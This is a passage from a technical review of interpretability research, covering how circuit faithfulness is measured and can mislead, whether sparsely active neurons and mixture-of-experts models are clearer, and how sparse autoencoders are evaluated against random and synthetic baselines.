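They also argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look simpler than it is, because putting a model into an unfamiliar state should usually harm its performance. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches many combinations of nodes and keeps those that work, so it can find the exceptions, including any that benefit from normalisation.

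When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, the model performed poorly. This showed that the circuit contains nodes the model needs, but not that the model uses them in the same way as the circuit. For example, a node that registers the gender of names could be essential to the full model and also be part of a circuit that relies on the wrong name.

Necessity is also harder to achieve than sufficiency. Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 16 prompts from their model with sparsely active neurons. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits kept at least 95% of the probability of the right word, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, so the model must have other ways to produce the same word. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency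 and necessity.

Another commenter on Drori's post points out that ablating many nodes at once can hide their importance. If one discarded node adds 5 to the score of the correct word and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although the model depends on each. The commenter proposes removing a random selection of the discarded nodes, or letting an optimiser choose the selection that does the most damage. A circuit passes only if it works no matter which of the other nodes are present. The optimiser must choose one selection for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

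*Causal scrubbing*, a method from 2022, also tests what researchers say each node means. As Gao and colleagues describe it, it has two requirements:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them must not affect performance. For example, if any value above a threshold is supposed to mean "this variable is a string", one such value should work as well as another.
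2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance.

Mean ablation checks a weaker version of the second requirement, using one typical value instead of the full range. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks, and that early experiments suggested the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They think full confidence in the circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing.

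### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Even for a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers calculate it. Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The task is called *indirect object identification*. The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the correct name to the other one:

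faithfulness = (circuit's preference / full model's preference) × 100%

The paper that first described the circuit reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated nodes or connections, whether they used mean or resample ablation, and whether they treated each word position separately. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on these choices. A negative score means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

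The score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose the full model scores the correct name above the incorrect one by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Averaging these margins before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives a perfect score of 100%. Calculating a score for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but the first method hides this because the errors cancel. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

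A circuit can also reproduce a model's successes without reproducing its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports a manually identified circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 that reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. But a circuit for a different task, completing descriptions of Python functions, reproduced 69.4% of the errors. Gao and colleagues' pruning method may encourage this mismatch because it rewards correct answers instead of agreement with the model, so a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes would score better than one that copies them.

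Testing a circuit on a single prompt is weaker still. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit and a model can compute very different functions that agree on one input. Each of the 16 circuits from Korznikov and colleagues comes from one prompt, which limits what they can show.

Better scores don't always identify better circuits either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. Between circuits of the same size from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts.

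Drori expects fewer problems with *attribution graphs*, which trace a model's computation through the entries of a sparse dictionary, because the method for simplifying them doesn't directly optimise performance on the task. But they can still misrepresent how a model reaches its answers. In a toy logic network with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that one kind of dictionary could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps while still matching the network's behaviour.

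### Many circuits for one task

Even a circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

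In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also see no good reason to reject an explanation just because it has one more node than another. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer possible explanations, so learning more tasks may reduce the number. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These counts include every circuit that works by itself, whether or not the network depends on it.

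In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the task with two names. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, about as many as chance would produce. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. When the researchers removed one circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

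Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task operate side by side in the normal model. Their removal test makes this less certain. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model no longer does the task. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The researchers also found a circuit with three connections, and could find another good circuit after removing any one of the three. Such a tiny circuit may reveal more about the search than about GPT-2, because they used zero ablation and Drori's search could find a circuit even for a nonsense task.

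The circuit a search finds can also change when no one is looking for alternatives. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes to the data or the search settings produced very different circuits. One cause is that a component's measured effect varies greatly between inputs.

A circuit that isn't unique can still identify something the model depends on. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for single logical steps with circuits for multi-step proofs. In a sparse model, they removed the components that appeared only in the circuits for multi-step proofs. Accuracy fell on those proofs but stayed largely the same on single steps, as expected if the removed components help to combine steps.

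Zhang tested circuits by repairing a damaged model. After removing 70% of an image model's weights without retraining it, Zhang restored only the missing weights inside the circuit for one kind of object. Across 100 kinds, this reversed 93% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators, which had fallen from 92% to 48%, returned to 92%. These circuits contain much of what the model needs, but they come from the dense model and average about 11,000 nodes each, far too many for a person to read.

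## Do sparsely active neurons have clearer meanings?

A circuit is easier to read if each of its neurons stands for one thing. Sparse activity might help, because when few neurons respond at once, a network has less room to spread a concept over many of them. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to build sparse activity into language models by changing the function that turns each neuron's summed input into an activation.

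### Making neurons compete

The usual function in transformers at the time, GeLU, treats every neuron separately. It is close to *x* × sigmoid(1.7*x*), where sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, the usual formula for attention weights:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of sums for a whole layer, so each neuron's output depends on the other neurons' sums. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the large values suppress the small ones. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A concept that strongly activates one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a concept spread over many neurons becomes much weaker. The result is only approximately sparse, since softmax never gives an exact zero.

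With this change alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding *LayerNorm*, a normalisation step that subtracts the average of a list from each number in it, then divides by the list's standard deviation. The new models then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To test whether the neurons were easier to understand, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they had one or two minutes to look for a pattern in about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the words shaded by activation. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

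In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary model. The difference is about five neurons in 60 and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

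Competition between neurons may not explain the whole gain. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The size of the gain also depended on the rater. All three raters accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, but two accepted about 40% of the ordinary neurons, while the third, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, accepted only about 20%.

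### What normalisation lets back in

LayerNorm, the step that restored performance, also undoes much of SoLU's suppression of spread-out patterns. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0), which is concentrated in one neuron, into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and turns (1, −1, 1, −1), which is spread over four, into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). The largest value in the first pattern is then almost nine times the largest in the second. LayerNorm turns these results into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, −1, 1, −1). This returns the spread-out pattern to its original values, and the largest value in the first pattern is now less than twice the largest in the second.

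Softmax divides every entry by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels that division, so a model that used *x* × exp(*x*) before LayerNorm would give the same outputs. The division changes the activations that the raters looked at, which came from before LayerNorm, but not what later layers receive.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is how their models kept features that don't line up with neurons. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and the researcher knew which activations were which, but the difference was large. If the suspicion is right, someone who studied only the activations before LayerNorm could believe they understood the whole layer while missing features the model needs.

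The researchers also saw the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could pack features together again. They later added a warning about their measure to the paper, because a neuron's strongest activations can share a clear theme even when its weaker ones do not. This is a particular risk when designers are trying to make the strong activations clean. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore evidence only about strong activations.

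### A few hundred neurons in an ordinary model

The SoLU researchers assumed that ordinary neurons were a poor starting point for interpretation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model not trained to have sparse activations. They compared how many neurons a circuit needs with how many entries it needs from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

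Their main task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose the most important units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. Let *m* be the margin by which the model scores the right verb above the wrong one, and let *m*₀ be that margin when every unit is fixed at its average. Then

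faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit working − *m*₀) / (*m* for the full model − *m*₀)

completeness = (*m* with everything but the circuit working − *m*₀) / (*m* for the full model − *m*₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, when the full model's margin is 4 and *m*₀ is 0, a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 if it gives a margin of 3.6 on its own, and a completeness of 0.1 if the rest of the model gives 0.4 on its own.

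Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual comparison. Earlier studies had compared dictionary entries with the *output* of an MLP layer, the list of numbers that the layer adds to the hidden state. Each number is a weighted sum over all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with single entries of the output.

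The other change was the method for estimating each unit's importance. The common method, *integrated gradients*, measures how sensitive the answer is to a unit at several steps between the unit's activations on the two sentences in a pair, then averages the results. With this method, circuits made of neurons still needed somewhat more units than circuits made of dictionary entries. A newer method, *RelP*, holds the nonlinear parts of the calculation fixed, including the attention weights, so that one backward pass gives an estimate for every unit. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with sparse autoencoders closed. The final tests ran on the original model, not the simplified one that RelP uses for its estimates.

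Llama's weights and activations were the same throughout, so these gains came from choosing and ranking units better. The wiring was still not sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. In a much smaller, weight-sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit for closing quotation marks with only nine connections.

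A computation that uses few neurons may still use neurons whose meanings are unclear. To see what the neurons meant, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by some factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

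Arora and colleagues then varied the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group across 50 questions of this kind, and in most cases this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The descriptions of these neurons therefore match what they do, but the researchers chose the neurons for their descriptions, so they may not be typical of the 257. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

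### What counts as one job?

Cammarata makes a broader claim about typical neurons, estimating that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model.

These figures depend on how broad a neuron's job can be and still count as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalisation* and argues that it explains most of the neurons that still look polysemantic. Someone who knows the neuron's history can see why the three belong together, but a rater with two minutes and no history might see two unrelated patterns.

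They also depend on how far down the range of activations a reader looks. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to people around him. Cammarata treats these weaker responses as extensions of a single function, but says that the exact percentage depends on where one draws these lines and warns against relying on it too heavily.

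The tools can also make a neuron's meaning seem less clear than it is. One tool examined only the preceding text, so some activations of the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated to ships. The neuron was often active because the next word would be "boat".

In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues tried to define a neuron's "job" more precisely. Each time a neuron was active, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped these occasions into *modes*. Most neurons in the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

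They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy. Random text seldom mentions Utah, for example, so a high score doesn't show whether a neuron that responds to Colorado also responds to other western states. A harder test asked the language model to predict the neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

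Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, and those were also the easiest to describe. This bears on the worry that weak activations in SoLU models carried features the model needed. Tigges and colleagues could delete all but the strongest 7.8% of expert activations with little harm, but they did not delete any from the *shared expert*, a block of neurons that processes every token. Including those neurons, inneratom-ai calculates that the test keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. The deletions could also have removed features that matter only on rare inputs, since losing those might raise average loss only slightly.

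### Reading what a neuron writes

Researchers usually describe a neuron by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron adds to the hidden state. They explain why this is simpler in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the hidden state, so its contribution always lies along the same line. The size of the contribution varies with the activation, and a negative activation reverses its direction.

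A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated inputs, and so look polysemantic, while still making one kind of contribution to the output. The neuron that adds "John" in unrelated prompts is an example. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

This result is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns only what a neuron contributes at one moment. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't tell us which prompts will activate it, and a full account needs both. The same study found that changing a single neuron was rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong. It usually took changes to many neurons, even though most of them represented something related to the fact. So each neuron can be easy to interpret while the calculation is still spread over many of them.

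In the companion piece, the researchers used these readings to pick neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A badly misread neuron would probably fail at these tasks, so success is better evidence for a reading than a plausible description is. The evidence covers only neurons chosen because they looked useful.

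All these studies found clear neurons in models that weren't trained to activate sparsely. Enforced sparsity is therefore probably not necessary for clear neurons, but it could still make them clearer. To test this, researchers have to interpret a sparse model and a dense one in the same way, as Elhage and colleagues did and as Korznikov and colleagues did later with automated descriptions. Both studies found clearer neurons in the sparser model, but they judged neurons largely by the passages that activated them most. The gap might shrink if researchers also judged the neurons in both models by their outputs and modes.

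### Do experts specialise?

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to test sparsity, because each token uses only a few of the model's blocks of neurons, called *experts*. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, built toy models that had to compress 100 features and then reconstruct them. One was a dense network with 20 dimensions. The others divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, and a small component called a *router* chose which experts to use for each input.

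The researchers measured the number of features per dimension, where anything above 1 means superposition. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts increased. Their explanation is that features in different experts can't interfere with each other, so each feature competes only with the others in its own expert.

The paper attributes the effect to *network sparsity*, the share of experts in use at once. But the three mixture-of-experts networks used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts (25%, 20% and 25%), so that share can't explain why superposition kept falling from each network to the next. The networks differed much more in how many experts they had and how small each expert was.

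The paper also suggests that such models might be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". But in this comparison, the dense network reconstructed the features better at every level of feature sparsity, although its lead shrank as the number of experts grew.

Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" if they don't interfere with each other, whether or not they line up with neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). The two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to both. Reducing superposition in this sense doesn't necessarily make a single neuron easier to interpret.

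Even by this measure, specialisation was patchy. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks of ten experts each from ordinary random starting weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of interference, and 387 had only one, although each expert had ten dimensions. When the router started with a different set of features assigned to each expert, the number with no interference-free feature fell from 461 to 335. These are small networks with artificial, independent features, and the researchers say they are uncertain how far the results carry over to language models.

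In real mixture-of-experts models, neurons can look unusually selective: their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. inneratom-ai found that this was true only for the tokens that the router sends to them. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly numbers will look like a number neuron, regardless of how it would respond to other text. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with *k-means*, a standard clustering method, the neurons of two such models looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

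Cammarata describes neurons in mixture-of-experts models as "roughly similar" in clarity to those in dense models, which suggests that running only a few experts at a time does not make neurons much clearer.

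## Do sparse dictionaries find understandable parts?

SoLU and mixture-of-experts models have sparse activity built into them. A sparse autoencoder instead leaves a trained model unchanged and learns to describe its activations with a few entries, called *latents*, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a single latent will represent a feature that superposition has spread over many neurons.

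The method comes from *sparse coding* in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary to describe natural images with few active entries. The entries resembled the patterns that individual cells in the visual cortex respond to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder receives a list of activations, *x*, from one place in a model, such as the neurons of one MLP layer at one token. It then takes three steps:

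1. An *encoder* computes how active each latent is: *f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *e*). Here *E* is a matrix of learned weights and *e* a list of learned constants.
2. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps most entries of *f* at zero.
3. A *decoder* rebuilds the activations: *x̂* = *Df* + *d*. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a learned constant, *d*.

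The original version trains the encoder and decoder together to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty on the code. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild them exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so training favours the code with one active latent. That code describes the network correctly if it has a single feature in the third direction, but not if it has two separate features that happened to occur together.

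Newer designs often replace the penalty. *TopK* keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each code and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK* applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. None of these designs uses human concepts or the latents' effects on the model's output as a training target, so researchers can use both to test the result independently.

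### Latents compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents.

Bricken and colleagues had one of their team rate latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The SoLU raters had looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, so the researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and rated examples from each separately. The ratings reflected how specific a description was and how well it fitted both the activations and the unit's effect on the output. The researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8, and a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what it represented. Across 412 intervals from 162 units, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Weak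 activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong ones.

Automated tests gave the same ranking. The language model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used only the description to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens each unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, and guessing would score 50%.

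For example, one latent responds mostly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model predicted Arabic text less well. When they held the latent at its highest observed value after a prompt listing the numbers 1 to 10, the model generated text that matched the latent's description.

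Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction tests how much the whole dictionary captures. The reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and one from a dictionary with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. These figures include the contribution of every latent, including any that nobody can interpret.

The comparison with neurons doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the dictionary also has eight times as many units as the layer. Separating positive from negative values can't explain the difference, since the layer's neurons also use ReLU. The ratings describe the typical working latent rather than the whole dictionary, because Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of the 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and 292 were active extremely rarely and had other unusual properties.

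*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* soon documented an independent replication, and later projects applied sparse autoencoders to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. With millions of latents to describe, researchers came to depend on automated scores, so it became important to know what they could conclude from a high score.

### High scores from untrained models

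Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models that had random weights:

- **Fully randomised.** They replaced every weight, including the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, with random numbers. The numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
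- **Randomised except for tokens.** They did the same but kept the trained vectors for input and output tokens.
- **Untrained.** They used the weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training began.
- **Noise control.** They kept the trained model but replaced its input with fresh random numbers at every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

Researchers calculate automated interpretation scores in several ways. In *simulation* scoring, a language model uses a latent's description to predict how strongly the latent activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In *detection*, which takes less compute, the model uses the description to identify passages that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Heap and colleagues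 mainly used fuzzing. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and measured how reliably the language model ranked correctly marked passages above incorrectly marked ones.

In the largest model, the interpretation scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Training made a clearer difference to the scores in the smallest models. In many cases, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well.

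Despite this result, the latents differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens in the passages that activated it most. A latent that responds only to the word "file" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few.

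Latents that respond to a particular word are easy to describe, because a language model needs only to write "activates on the word 'file'" and then look for that word. A latent that detects sarcasm would be more informative but would probably score lower. The noise control suggests that a high score requires little, since an autoencoder can find latents that respond to particular tokens once each token has a consistent vector, even a random one.

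Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why random networks give such readable latents. The first is that language is already sparse, since any one word or topic seldom appears, and that random networks preserve this structure. Suppose the input is a sparse list of features *z* combined through a matrix *D*, so that *x* = *Dz*. A layer that multiplies *x* by random weights *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

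The result is still a combination of the same few features, but each now points in a new direction. An autoencoder can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. The researchers passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one built from sparse features and the other plain random noise. Before the data passed through the network, an autoencoder could describe the first kind with a much sparser code than the second, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. Word vectors from GloVe also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. These toy experiments show that both explanations are possible, but they don't show which one accounts for the results in Pythia.

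### Replies from defenders

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random model in 2023, shuffling the entries within each of their transformer's weight matrices and training a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of the dictionary's latents responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. The researchers concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

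Defenders of sparse autoencoders made a similar case when the first version of the Pythia study appeared. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one person quoted, apparently the researcher Leo Gao, blamed the evaluation method and bet that latents from random networks would be much worse. A commenter pointed out that all three sample latents from random models in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens. The commenter had also found that one latent in a trained model tracked a token's position in the text, and argued that a random transformer would not produce such a latent.

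The two sides agree on more than the title of the Pythia study suggests. Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as proof that sparse autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, but they explicitly don't deny that this happens. They also mention an earlier chess study, in which sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from transformers trained on games than from random ones. They suspect that the results differ for language because its rare words correspond to meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

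The automated score is repeatable, but it may still measure the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin checked several other measures on artificial activations with known features, but could not check this one because the artificial features have no meaning to describe in words. The score also failed to separate four similar autoencoder designs reliably once Chanin allowed for variation between training runs, so it can reveal large differences but is a poor guide to small ones.

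### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Experiments on random models test whether readable latents depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an autoencoder finds the right directions when real features exist. Three of the researchers had earlier worked on *Sparse Transformer*. The team created artificial activations by adding together features they had chosen. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

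When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK captured about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, also recovered almost none. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every code left less room for alternative solutions.

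In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs captured about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, but some features are active far more often than others. At the frequencies used in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder that misses most of the features can therefore still describe much of the activity. But the missing features could matter to someone looking for a rare behaviour, and the reconstruction scores don't show how many are missing. They were identical even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others did.

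The experiment may also be harder than the real task. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the autoencoders that the same researchers trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B typically had one active latent for every 14 dimensions. On the other hand, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or above. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

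They used two tests besides reconstruction and automated descriptions. In *probing*, they picked the latents that best distinguished texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and trained a simple classifier on them. Random guessing would score 0.5. In *editing*, they tried to change one fact without disturbing others. For example, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

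The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents.

| Version | Variation captured | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

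Across three model layers and several designs, fully trained dictionaries captured significantly more variation than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the restricted versions match fully trained ones. Their headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each test, but no single version does well on all of them.

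The version that did best at editing could still learn a good deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to a useful feature found in training. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a useful feature, lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681. With directions fixed completely, the score fell to 0.554. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but fail to change the intended one. Useful editing seems to need only a surprisingly small amount of learning in the decoder.

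Automated descriptions of fully trained latents scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.88 for latents whose directions were kept near their random start. But they describe when a latent is active, and the encoder that determines this was trained in both cases. With a random encoder, which is a stricter baseline, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore made the latents much easier to describe, while learning accurate directions added little to the score.

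All these versions also used activations from a trained model. If a random direction in those activations separates positive from negative reviews, the model may have mostly separated them already. Korznikov and colleagues offer another explanation, that some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Either way, a good probing score is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

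### Different dictionaries for the same model

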